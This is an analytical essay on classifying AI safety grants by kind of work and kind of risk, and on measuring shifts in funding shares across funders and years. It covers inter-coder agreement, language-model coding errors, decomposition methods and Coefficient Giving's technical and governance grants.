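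Research on cooperation between AI systems studies how systems acting for different people or companies could bargain, keep agreements and avoid conflict. Much of the work is technical, but the harm it addresses is a structural risk because it could occur even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted. The codebook below records both the technical work and the structural risk, but counts the grant under structural risk in the five-category total. That choice adds money to the newer categories by definition, and because there are so few of these grants, a single large one could look like a trend. General support for Macroscopic, which works on misuse and AI welfare as well as cooperation, would probably have to stay unallocated.

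### Why not use the funder's own scheme?

Coefficient Giving's own scheme, as Berger and Oehlsen describe it, divides its AI work into visibility (understanding what AI systems can do and where they are heading), safeguards (technical and policy measures against the worst outcomes) and capacity (the people and institutions needed to respond). None of the three matches any of the five categories in the broadening claim.

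| Funder's heading | Examples | Where the money would go in a count by category |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Model evaluations, forecasting, journalism | Technical, governance or neither |
| Safeguards | Alignment methods, information security, policy proposals | Technical, security or governance |
| Capacity | Fellowships, courses, conferences | Field-building |

The safeguards heading causes the most trouble because it covers both alignment and policy work. A funder could move all its alignment money into policy, the sort of change the broadening claim describes, without changing the safeguards total. The scheme also leaves out AI welfare, and its headings overlap. Berger and Oehlsen put threat modelling (working out how an attack or failure might happen) under visibility, while Coefficient Giving lists RAND's threat modelling for model weights under safeguards.

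The scheme improves on the five categories in one way, by separating evaluations from alignment methods. It is therefore better suited to examining the complaint that funders pay to measure dangerous systems but not to fix them. The scheme describes how a grant is supposed to help, and the FAR.AI grant would fall between safeguards and capacity just as awkwardly as it falls between technical research and field-building.

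### A short codebook

A codebook should record the kind of work and the kind of risk separately, much as the British health scheme codes each award by type of research and by disease. Carter and colleagues show that, among funders they could compare over time, the two most basic types of research fell from 68% of spending in 2004/05 to 53% in 2014, while the mix of diseases changed relatively little. A single list that mixed diseases and types of research would have made it hard to tell that the funders had changed their methods much more than their targets. The central uncertainty about AI safety funding is also whether funders have changed their methods more than their targets.

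The first column of codes is for the work:

| Kind of work | What the grant mainly pays for |
|---|---|
| Technical | Methods for making AI systems behave as intended, or tests of what they can and will do (sub-code: methods or evaluations) |
| Governance | Research, advice or advocacy on laws, policies and institutions, including tools for checking compliance |
| Security | Protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, or protecting others from attacks made with AI (note which) |
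| Field-building | Training, fellowships, events or workspace (note the field if the description names one) |
| Other | Philosophy, forecasting, data on AI trends, journalism |
| Unallocated | General support to an organisation with no clear main activity |

The second is for the risk:

| Kind of risk | What the description mentions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems acting against the intentions of their developers or users |
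| Misuse | A person, group or state using AI to do harm |
| Structural | Harm from changes in power, the economy or institutions, without one system failing or one person misusing it |
| AI welfare | Harm to AI systems themselves |
| Not stated | No particular risk, or several with none clearly the main one |

Five rules go with the codes:

1. Classify the stated purpose. Use the recipient's main activity only for general support, and ignore the programme label.
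2. Read the funder's description and the recipient's own pages from around the time of the award, and save copies of both.
3. Give each grant one code for work and one for risk. Note any other purposes, but use them only to test the result with an equal split.
4. To produce the five categories, count a grant as AI welfare or structural risk if that is its risk code. Otherwise, count it by kind of work. Report field-building, other and unallocated money on separate lines.
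5. If a rule changes, recode every year with the new version.

NIH tells its coders to read the whole abstract and consult no outside sources, which makes their decisions easier to reproduce. AI safety grant entries are usually too short to rely on alone, so rule 2 gives coders more information but makes their decisions somewhat less consistent. Rule 3 has a precedent in the British Heart Foundation's *Classification of research*, which asks applicants for the one code that best describes their research activity but allows up to ten subject codes. Multiple codes make grants easier to find but dollars harder to total, because someone has to divide each grant's money between them.

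Rule 4 moves some grants out of the governance category. Grants for advice on competition between great powers, for instance, count as structural risk. Applying the rule to every year at least keeps old and new grants of this kind in the same category. Some grants could also fit under either misuse or structural risk. Berger and Oehlsen treat an authoritarian government's use of AI for surveillance as misuse, and so does this codebook, because someone is deliberately using AI to do harm. Another analyst might classify the resulting concentration of power as structural risk.

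Here is how the codebook handles some of the grants above, plus one from Founders Pledge to a British think tank:

| Grant | Amount | Work | Risk | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research and governance teams, 2025 | $28,675,000 | Technical | Not stated | Technical |
| FAR.AI, events and outreach, 2025 | $6,650,000 | Field-building | Not stated | Field-building |
| FAR.AI, general support, 2022 | $625,000 | Technical | Not stated | Technical |
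| FAR.AI, manipulation tests, 2026 | $500,000 | Technical (evaluations) | Misuse | Technical |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, polling and communications, 2026 | $100,000 | Governance | Not stated | Governance |

Only one of the five has a usable risk code. Coders shouldn't guess the missing codes, but missing codes can distort a trend. Coefficient Giving's newer entries tend to have shorter descriptions, so the proportion marked "not stated" will probably rise. Under rule 4, that would make AI welfare and structural risk look smaller in recent years than they were.

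### Checking whether two coders agree

A codebook is of little use if two people apply it to the same grants and get different totals. The simplest check is the percentage of grants on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance, especially if most grants belong to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

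Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether 100 grants are governance:

| | Ben: governance | Ben: not governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: governance | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: not governance | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 grants, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "governance" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and both would say "not governance" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, so pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

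Counting grants treats each one as equally important. Suppose 99 of the grants are worth $200,000 each and the other is worth $28,675,000, the size of the FAR.AI grant. If the large grant is one of the ten that only Ana calls governance, she and Ben still agree on 85% of grants, but on only 35% of the dollars. Ana's governance total is $34.5 million and Ben's is $5.0 million. Kappa falls to about 0.03 when the same formula uses dollars instead of counts. An analysis that totals dollars should report agreement both by grant count and by dollars.

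Weighting grants by dollars can also make agreement look higher. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three people read 651 descriptions of grants to American universities and decide whether each grant was for research. All three agreed on 77% of the descriptions, and those grants accounted for 91% of the dollars when the sample was weighted to represent the full set. Kappa between pairs of readers ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

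Even with 91% agreement, readers reached different totals for research. One classified 10.2% of the dollars as research and another classified 14.2%, almost 40% more. Because the category was small, disagreements over a modest share of all the money changed its total a lot. This problem is likely to be worse for AI welfare. Coders should report the range of totals for each category as well as their overall agreement.

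Kappa can be low for a rare category even when coders agree on almost every grant. If two coders each put two of 100 grants in AI welfare and have one of them in common, they agree on 98 grants, but kappa is only 0.49. In small samples, kappa can also be lower for a question with more agreement, or undefined. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, reports agreement between two coding passes on ten programmes. Agreement on eight of the ten gave a kappa of 0.412 for one question, while agreement on seven gave 0.559 for another. For a third question, both passes gave every programme the same answer, so the formula became zero divided by zero and kappa was undefined. Publishing the full table of both coders' answers avoids most of the confusion.

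A person working alone can also be inconsistent. One of Koomullil's readers reclassified 150 descriptions some weeks later, without seeing the first answers, and gave the same answer (research, not research or unclear) only 75% of the time. The three readers also differed in how often they said "unclear", from 16% to 25% of descriptions. Coders could easily differ in the same way over the codebook's "unallocated" and "not stated" codes unless they practise on shared examples first.

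Discussion settles disagreements better than a majority vote. Koomullil's readers met to discuss the 152 descriptions they had disagreed on. In 84 cases, only one reader had originally chosen "research", and after discussion the group chose it for 46 of them. The readers may have been influenced by one another's answers, but they also had to consider the minority view. Coders should keep their first answers so that others can see how much discussion changed them.

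Carter and colleagues found that trained coders still vary in how they classify awards, and estimated that coding takes about 12 minutes per award. At that speed, two people coding 500 grants each would need 200 hours in total. The British funders had two people code every award in their first analysis, but only about a third of awards in 2014. For AI safety grants, it would make sense for two people to code every large grant and a random sample of the small ones.

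### Using a language model to classify grants

A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of grants much faster than people can. Koomullil had three models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, use the same codebook to classify all 121,070 distinct descriptions in the tax data. The models disagreed on 20% of the descriptions, which accounted for 11% of the dollars. Estimates of total research funding, including one from a simpler rule-based program, ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion.

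Taking the majority answer from several models helps less than one might hope, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. All three models differed from the humans' final answer on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with about 0.2% if their errors had been independent.

An analyst can correct much of a model's bias by using a sample classified by a person to estimate how far the model overcounts or undercounts a category, then adjusting the model's total. In Koomullil's study, eight ways of predicting the answers gave totals within $0.4 billion of one another after this correction. But the corrected total depends on which human reader the analyst treats as correct, and replacing one reader with another changed it by as much as $3.93 billion. The study is a single-author preprint about a much simpler decision than this codebook requires, so models may well disagree more about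 AI safety grants.

A detailed codebook helps models classify more accurately, but they don't always follow it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on classifying political events in news reports. With only the category names, the models scored an average of 0.457 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised that to 0.633. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries, with the definitions unchanged, then changed 21.2% of the answers. Larger models might be more consistent. The test takes little effort, so anyone classifying grants with a model should run it and report the result.

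Errors like these can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 text-classification tasks from published social science with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. Error rates were highest for results close to the threshold for statistical significance, approaching 70%. By choosing among models and rewording the instructions, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

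Those models are more than a year old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But Baumann and colleagues found that a model's accuracy explained much less of the risk than the nature of the task did. A count of AI safety grants has the same weakness, since the choice of model or prompt could easily cause a small change in a category's share. Choosing both before looking at the totals would reduce the temptation to pick a convenient answer.

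A model can also agree with human coders without applying the intended concept. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) argues that researchers have come to treat agreement as proof of validity, although a model may be responding to surface features of the text. This could be a serious problem in a study of change over time, because the words people use for AI safety work have changed too. One way to check is to remove terms such as "AI safety" and "AI security" from a sample of grant descriptions and see whether the model's codes change.

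Many AI safety grants also come with very little text for a model to classify. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) used a model to classify education grants from the US National Science Foundation, and excluded those with fewer than 40 substantive words. That removed only 19 of 8,715 grants, because most had full abstracts. In the FAR.AI description, only 23 words explain what $28.7 million will pay for. A model that must choose one category will do so even without enough information, often with a plausible explanation, so the instructions should let it choose "unallocated" or "not stated".

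The public record of AI safety grants is small enough for people to read every large grant, and those grants account for most of the money. Baumann and colleagues also found that using just 100 human labels, with no model labels, often gave the best protection against false positives. A model is probably most useful here for coding every grant after people have finished, so that they can check where its labels differ from theirs, starting with the largest grants.

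## Turning classified grants into shares that can be compared across years

Coding produces a list of grants, each with a category. To get a trend, an analyst has to decide which total to divide by, which year a five-year grant belongs to, which year to compare against and whether to pool the funders. Any of these decisions can change the result by five percentage points or more, even if everyone agrees on how each grant is coded.

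The portfolio below is invented, with amounts in millions of dollars. To keep it simple, it has no field-building or unallocated money.

| Category | 2022 | 2025 | Growth | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60 | 180 | ×3 | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Governance | 25 | 120 | ×4.8 | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| Security | 10 | 60 | ×6 | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| AI welfare | 1 | 10 | ×10 | 1% | 2.5% | +1.5 |
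| Structural risk | 4 | 30 | ×7.5 | 4% | 7.5% | +3.5 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | ×4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

### Shares and what to divide by

As a formula, a category's share in a given year is:

share = category's dollars / total dollars

Technical money triples, but the total quadruples, so the technical share falls to three quarters of what it was:

new share = old share × (category's growth / total growth) = 60% × 3/4 = 45%

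Inflation doesn't affect shares, because it shrinks the value of every dollar in a given year equally. It does affect comparisons of dollar totals across years, though not by much when totals quadruple in three years.

The technical share falls by 15 percentage points, or 25% of its starting value. AI welfare's share rises by only 1.5 points, but that makes it two and a half times as large. The choice of unit can therefore make either change sound large or small. UKRI's *Largest study of UK health research funding released today*, a press release from the British government's research funding body, shows how easily the units get mixed up. It puts cancer's share of health research money at 20.3% for 2004 and 16.8% for 2022, and gives the fall since 2018 as "2.1%". The 2018 share was 18.9% if that means percentage points, or about 17.2% if it means per cent.

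It also helps to calculate each category's share of the growth. The invented portfolio grew by 300, of which technical research received 120, or 40%. That is less than its 60% share in 2022 but more than any other category received, so "Funders moved away from technical research" would be a poor description of these numbers.

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. For example, *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (Uchiba and Miyazaki, 2026) examines what mathematicians post about AI. Between July and September 2026, the number of posts about AI's capability or usefulness rose from 75 to 99. These posts fell from 48.1% to 28.4% of posts about AI and mathematics, but rose from 2.66% to 3.19% of all posts. The two shares moved in opposite directions because the mathematicians were writing about AI much more often.

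For AI safety grants, the main choice is whether to include field-building and unallocated money in the denominator. Suppose the invented funders also spent 20 on these in 2022 and 200 in 2025. If this money is included, the technical share falls from 50% to 30%, a drop of 20 points instead of 15. The governance share falls from 20.8% to 20% instead of rising five points.

Leaving this money out gives a cleaner comparison between technical research and the newer categories. But it also hides whether training programmes took most of the growth, so an analyst should publish shares calculated both with and without this money in the total.

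### Measuring the whole mix

With five categories there are five changes in share, and it is useful to have one number for how far the mix moved. The simplest is half the sum of the absolute changes, meaning the changes with their minus signs removed:

D = ½ × (|change 1| + |change 2| + … + |change 5|)

For the invented portfolio, D = ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 1.5 + 3.5) = 15 points. The sum is halved because it counts each shifted point twice, once as a loss in one category and once as a gain in another. To restore the 2022 mix, the funders would have to move 15% of their 2025 money, or 60, back into technical research. Political scientists use the same measure for how far votes move between parties from one election to the next.

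D doesn't show which way the money moved or whether the portfolio became more varied. For variety, the formula is the effective number of categories, where s₁ to s₅ are the five shares written as fractions:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

In 2022 the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.0016 = 0.4342, so N is 2.3. In 2025 they add up to 0.3213, so N is 3.1. This means the 2025 money was spread about as widely as if it had been split equally among a little over three categories.

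D can be large even when N does not change. If technical research and governance had swapped their 2022 shares, D would be 35 points, but N would still be 2.3.

Small categories also barely affect N, because squaring a small share makes it tiny. If the funders had given nothing to AI welfare in 2025 and kept their other grants the same, N would have been 3.0 instead of 3.1. N is therefore a poor test of whether funders took up AI welfare, and the category's dollars and share are a better one.

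### What one large grant does

Now suppose the funders made one more grant in 2025, of 100, for technical research. The total rises to 500 and the picture changes:

| | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 with the extra grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| Governance | 25% | 30% | 24% |
| Security | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| AI welfare | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Structural risk | 4% | 7.5% | 6% |
| D, compared with 2022 | – | 15 points | 5 points |
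| Effective number | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The fall in the technical share shrinks from 15 points to 4. Governance now appears to have lost ground since 2022, even though it received exactly the same 120 as before. In general, adding a grant of size x to a category with share s, in a year with total T, raises that category's share by:

(1 − s) × x / (T + x)

Here that is 0.55 × 100 / 500, or 11 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives bounds for grants missing from the public record.

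Real portfolios are often this lopsided. By about June 2022, the Future Fund (2022), the FTX philanthropy that closed that November, had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million across all its causes. The 41 worth at least $500,000 totaled $109 million, or 83% of the money. The 119 smallest, each under $50,000, totaled about $2 million. A single $5 million grant to Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, equaled a quarter of the $20 million the fund had put into AI. Misclassifying that grant would distort the shares of funding more than misclassifying a hundred of the smallest ones.

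The easiest way to test whether a trend depends on a few decisions is to leave out the largest grant in each year and recalculate. Suppose every grant in the invented portfolio except the extra one is worth exactly 1. The technical share is then 59.6% in 2022 and 45% in 2025 once the largest grants are removed, so almost all of the original fall reappears.

The headline share should include large grants like this one. The 45% figure isn't necessarily the true one, because it leaves out the clearest evidence of what the funder wanted, which is its decision to put 100 into one alignment organisation. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is a real example. If the share without such grants shows a different trend, readers need to know that the trend depends on one or two decisions.

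Analysts can also count grants instead of dollars. In the invented portfolio, technical research falls from 60% of grants in 2022 (60 of 100) to 45% in 2025 (181 of 401), and the large grant has almost no effect on its share. But a count gives a student's summer stipend the same weight as a grant to a research institute. AI made up 29% of the Future Fund's grants, more than any other area, but only 15% of its dollars, behind effective altruism and biological risks. Much of the difference comes from the fund's regranting programme, which made 60 of the 76 AI grants. If a funder starts a programme of small fellowships in one category, that category's share of grants will jump while its share of dollars hardly changes.

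Resampling tests every grant at once. Imagine writing each of the 401 grants on a slip of paper, drawing a slip, noting it, putting it back and repeating until there are 401 notes. Some grants will appear twice or more and others not at all. The analyst calculates the technical share of this new portfolio, then repeats the whole process thousands of times, by computer. In the invented portfolio, the result depends mostly on how often the large grant turns up:

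| Times the large grant appears | Proportion of resamples | Typical technical share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 45% |
| Once | 37% | 56% |
| Twice | 18% | 63% |
| Three or more | 8% | 69% or higher |

Technical research's share ranges from about 41% to 70% in the middle 95% of resamples, and in roughly a quarter of them it has risen since 2022. Without the large grant, the range would be about 40% to 50%, and the fall from 60% would look reliable.

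Resampling usually measures the uncertainty from studying a sample instead of a whole population. The published grants are most of the population, so this range shows how much the result depends on which grants happened to be made. The analyst should resample recipients rather than individual grants, because several grants to one organisation are not independent decisions.

Uchiba and Miyazaki took a similar precaution. They found that 38 accounts were more often negative about matters such as credit and checking than about technical quality, by 19.4 points on average. They resampled whole accounts 5,000 times and got a range of 3.8 to 35.1 points. Because they kept each post's classification fixed, that range doesn't account for classification errors. A range for grants would also leave these out, unless the analyst repeated the resampling with a second coder's labels.

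### Dating a five-year grant

In January 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal grant of $11,955,246 over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The date comes from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records the earlier grant of $5,555,550, also over five years, to launch the centre in August 2016.

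An analyst can enter each grant in full in the year of the award, or spread it evenly over its life. The two methods give CHAI very different histories:

| Year | Dated by commitment ($ million) | Spread over the grant's life ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 0.46 |
| 2017 to 2020, each year | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 11.96 | 3.04 |
| 2022 to 2025, each year | 0 | 2.39 |

Counting each grant in the year it was committed shows CHAI's funding as two spikes with nothing between or after them, while spreading each grant over the years it covers shows a steady income that roughly doubles. Both columns total $17.5 million.

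The method strongly affects comparisons that start near 2021. With commitment dating, a 2021 base year counts all $12 million of the renewal as technical money, which makes any later fall in the technical share look bigger. A 2022 base year counts none of it, although CHAI was one year into a five-year grant. Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology create the same problem for the governance share.

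Foreign aid statisticians have long dealt with this problem. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles figures on aid, records commitments and disbursements separately. Its *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds. The OECD records the full amount of a commitment, however long payment takes. Disbursements are the sums a donor pays each year. According to the OECD, commitments reflect donors' policies and indicate future flows, while disbursements better describe what recipients experience.

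On that reasoning, dating grants by when they were committed is the better way to test whether funders changed their priorities, because it places each grant near the time of the decision. Spreading each grant over the years it covers better shows what kinds of work had funding in a given year. The claim that grantmaking has broadened is mostly about priorities, so the headline figures should use commitment dates.

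Spreading grants over their terms makes policy changes appear late. Suppose a funder with a constant budget makes only three-year grants, and one year it cuts the technical share of its new grants from 60% to 45%. The spread figures show a technical share of 55% that year, 50% the next and 45% only in the third. A study that stopped after the first year would find only a third of the change.

However, commitment dating exaggerates the effect of a single large award. If the invented technical grant of 100 runs for five years and every other grant lasts one, spreading the grant evenly over its term puts only 20 in 2025. The technical share that year is then 200/420, or 48%, and the fall since 2022 is 12 points instead of 4. The remaining 80 would raise the technical share over the next four years.

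Moving averages, which the OECD mentions as a way to smooth commitments, are a reasonable compromise. If we compare the average of 2021 and 2022 with the average of 2024 and 2025, for example, it matters less whether a funder signed a grant in December or January. But a short average can't spread a five-year grant over its full term. A three-year average would show CHAI receiving about $4 million a year from 2020 to 2022 and nothing from 2023 onwards.

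The grant databases have no column for a grant's length, so anyone who spreads a grant over several years has to look for it in the grant's description, if there is one. Even then, splitting the grant into equal yearly amounts is an assumption, since the funder may have paid more at the start or the end. Tax filings sometimes show the actual payments.

A grant's listed amount can also change after its date is fixed. Open Philanthropy notes that it updated the amount of the 2021 CHAI grant in April 2024. McAleese put the same grant at $11 million, which may be the earlier amount or a rounded one. If the update added money, dating the grant by its original commitment counts money committed in 2024 under 2021. An analyst with saved copies of the database could date the addition separately, which would be worth doing for a large top-up.

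### Choosing a base year

2022 is the usual base year for the claim that grantmaking has broadened, but it is an awkward choice because the Future Fund made grants only in that year.

The effect of including those grants depends on what they paid for. Suppose another funder had added 30 to the invented portfolio in 2022 and then closed. The 30 is close to the $32 million that McAleese estimates the Future Fund gave to AI safety, but the rest of the portfolio is made up, so the size of the effect is only illustrative.

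| How the closed funder's 30 is treated | Technical share in 2022 | Technical share in 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Included, all technical | 69% | 45% | −24 |
| Included, all governance | 46% | 45% | −1 |

If the funder that closed funded only governance, governance's share of the field falls from 42% to 30%, and the technical share hardly changes. The surviving funders behave the same way in all three rows.

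The grants that the Future Fund chose to describe suggest its AI money leaned towards technical work. They include the $5 million to Ought, which the fund justified as research on supervising AI systems, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. The clearest policy example is $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on skilled immigration and AI policy. Including the fund would probably raise the technical share in 2022 and make the later decline look steeper. But the two technical grants make up only about a third of the fund's AI money at that date, and it picked its examples partly because it found them interesting.

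The fund's "Artificial Intelligence" category doesn't separate technical research from governance. Another six grants, worth $2 million, are listed under "Great Power Relations", and the codebook might count some of them as structural risk if they concerned AI. Some of the $34 million for effective altruism probably paid for AI field-building. Including the fund therefore means coding its grants one by one from the surviving database.

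Leaving out the FTX fund makes sense when asking whether the surviving funders changed their priorities, and including it makes sense when asking what the field as a whole had money for. Leaving it out doesn't remove its influence entirely, because a surviving funder that filled the gaps FTX left would still appear to have changed its priorities.

Moving the base year to 2021 or 2023 creates other problems. A 2021 base excludes FTX money, but it includes the whole CHAI renewal if grants are dated by commitment. A 2023 base comes after ChatGPT's release, so it may miss the start of the shift. The best option is probably to average 2021 and 2022 twice, once with FTX money and once without. If the technical share falls against both averages, the choice of base year doesn't explain the trend.

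### Separating funders' choices from their growth

The field's technical share can fall even if no funder gives a smaller share to technical research. It is enough for a funder that always favoured governance to grow faster than the others. To tell these situations apart, start from the fact that the pooled share is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here w is a funder's share of all the money in a year and s is the technical share within that funder's own grants. The change in S between two years splits into two parts:

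change in S = Σ (average w × change in s) + Σ (average s × change in w)

Σ means "add up over all funders", and each average is the mean of the earlier and later values. The left-hand sum is the change within funders, and the right-hand sum is the change in their relative size.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to measure how much of the difference between two groups' death rates came from differences in their make-up, such as age, and how much from different death rates among similar people. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the formula and shows that it is a special case of a method economists use to study pay gaps. For grants, funders take the place of age groups and the technical share takes the place of the death rate.

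Suppose two funders, A and B, made all the grants in the original invented portfolio, without the extra grant or the closed funder:

| | A in 2022 | A in 2025 | B in 2022 | B in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Technical | 40 | 75 | 20 | 105 |
| Technical share (s) | 80% | 75% | 40% | 35% |
| Share of all money (w) | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

A's average weight is 0.375 and B's is 0.625, so the two parts are:

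- within funders: 0.375 × (−5) + 0.625 × (−5) = −5 points
- relative size: 77.5 × (−0.25) + 37.5 × 0.25 = −10 points

Each funder cut its technical share by only 5 points, and the other 10 points of the 15-point fall came from B's growth. A headline saying that funders cut the technical share by 15 points would overstate each funder's cut by a factor of three.

In a more extreme version, funder A stays at 50, of which 40 is technical, while funder B grows from 50 to 350 and keeps its technical share at 40%. The pooled technical share falls from 60% to 45%, even though neither funder has changed its priorities.

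Using averages avoids an arbitrary choice between the earlier and later years' weights. *Rising stroke burden in Uganda*, which uses the method to separate population growth from changes in stroke rates, gives the same reason for averaging. Oaxaca and Sierminska also describe Kitagawa's version with a third part, the interaction, for the effect of both factors changing together. The interaction is zero in the example because both funders cut their technical share by the same amount. If the fastest-growing funder had also changed its mix the most, the interaction could be large, and the two-part formula would split it equally between the other two parts.

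A funder that closes doesn't fit the formula, because it has no technical share in the later year. Uchiba and Miyazaki faced the same problem with people who posted in only one of the months they compared, and separated entry and exit from changes among the accounts that continued. One way to do this for funders is:

change in S = (C₁ − C₀) − x(X₀ − C₀) + e(E₁ − C₁)

C₀ and C₁ are the technical shares of the continuing funders in the earlier and later years. Funders that closed gave a fraction x of the earlier money, with a technical share of X₀. New funders gave a fraction e of the later money, with a technical share of E₁. In the example, the closed funder gave 30 in 2022, all for technical work. That was 23% of the year's money from all three funders. Its technical share was 40 points above the combined share of A and B, so its exit lowers the pooled share by 9.2 points. With this funder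 included, the pooled share falls by 24.2 points in total: 5 from changes within A and B, 10 from B's growth and 9.2 from the closure.

Changes in relative size, the second part of the formula, can reflect a real change in donors' priorities, even if A's and B's own priorities stay the same. For example, donors might move their money from A to B because they prefer B's approach. The result also depends on what counts as a funder. If money moved between two funds at Coefficient Giving, the change would count as "within" if Coefficient Giving is treated as one funder, and as "relative size" if each fund is treated separately.

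Coefficient Giving is so large that the pooled shares mostly reflect its grants, which limits what they show about the field as a whole. By Manifund's 2025 figures for the four funders compared earlier, a 10-point change in Coefficient Giving's technical share would move the pooled share by about 8 points, while the same change at SFF would move it by 0.7 points. It is therefore worth publishing each funder's shares beside the pooled figure.

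Researchers can do the calculation using only totals, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so they can do it even when individual records are private. Coefficient Giving could publish its yearly total for each category, including the grants it considers too sensitive to list, and outsiders could do the calculation from those totals. It would have to be careful with small categories, because if AI welfare had only one unpublished grant in a year, anyone could find its size by subtracting the published grants from the total.

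## Technical research and governance at Coefficient Giving, 2019 to 2026

Two outside counts of grants by Coefficient Giving, the funder that dominates the field's totals, give only weak support to the broadening claim. Together they seem to show a move from technical research to governance. One, from October 2024, found that technical grants other than evaluations had fallen by more than 80% since 2022, but the fall was smaller than it looked then and has since reversed. The other, from July 2026, found that governance funding had grown 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, but it omits more than $100 million that went to a single think tank in 2019 and 2021.

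### The count of technical grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published on 25 October 2024, uses the grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in Open Philanthropy's list. It separates policy grants from the rest and sorts the rest by topic, such as evaluations, field-building and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Evaluations received about $19 million of the $28 million in technical grants for 2024, mostly through one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models.

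Without evaluations, the totals fall quickly:

| Year | Technical grants without evaluations | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62,089,504 | – |
| 2023 | $43,417,089 | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10,808,390 | −83% |

The last row is a projection because the year had two months left. Grants for work other than evaluations came to about $9 million by late October, and multiplying that by 12/10 gives almost exactly the projected figure, so the author probably scaled up ten months to twelve. This works only if grants arrive evenly and the funder posts them at once, but the funder usually takes months to post a grant, and one large award in November could have brought the year's total to twice the projection.

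The funder's own figures for the full year are much higher. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports commitments of roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, including about $25 million for benchmarks of what AI agents can do. That leaves about $25 million for other technical work, 60% below the 2022 figure in the table. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a slightly lower technical total for 2024, $46 million, which would make the drop in other technical work 66%.

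These are still steep falls, though the comparison is rough. Some of the remaining $25 million may have paid for other kinds of evaluation, which would make the fall steeper. But the 2022 figure includes field-building and forecasting grants labeled as AI, which the funder's technical total for 2024 may exclude.

Much of the drop comes from excluding evaluations. With them included, technical funding fell from at least $62 million in 2022 to between $46 million and $50 million in 2024, a drop of about a fifth to a quarter. The 2022 figure doesn't count evaluations, so any funding they received that year would make the drop larger.

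The post divides technical grants into "direct" work, which aims to improve safety today, and "investment", which helps later through trained people or better information. It counts evaluations as investment, along with forecasting and field-building. The author treated evaluations separately because they worried that measuring dangerous systems well wouldn't stop anyone from building them, or guarantee that anyone acted on the results.

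Calling evaluations an investment probably understates their value. According to Berger, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks to measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. The author's worry is still fair, because using a test doesn't commit a government or company to anything. Either way, the money counts as technical under the codebook above, so moving it from alignment methods to evaluations isn't a shift to governance.

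The post also reports a fall in technical dollars, but the change in the technical share can't be calculated from it because its author identified the policy grants without publishing a total for them.

### Why the technical money fell

Another critic, Ozzie Gooen, wrote that Open Philanthropy gave surprisingly little to technical safety and perhaps had only one full-time grantmaker working on it. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, replied with reasons that had little to do with priorities. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for the previous year or two, and said this was partly because people with technical skills were hard to hire. But he also said that when his colleagues looked into what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

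A staff shortage can make the split of a funder's grants differ from its priorities. Suppose a funder wants to give $150 million to technical research and $100 million to governance. Its only technical grantmaker has time to investigate $50 million in grants, while its governance team can handle the full $100 million. Technical research then receives 33% of the funding, although the funder wants it to receive 60%. Hiring two more technical grantmakers with the same capacity would raise the share to 60% with no change in the funder's priorities.

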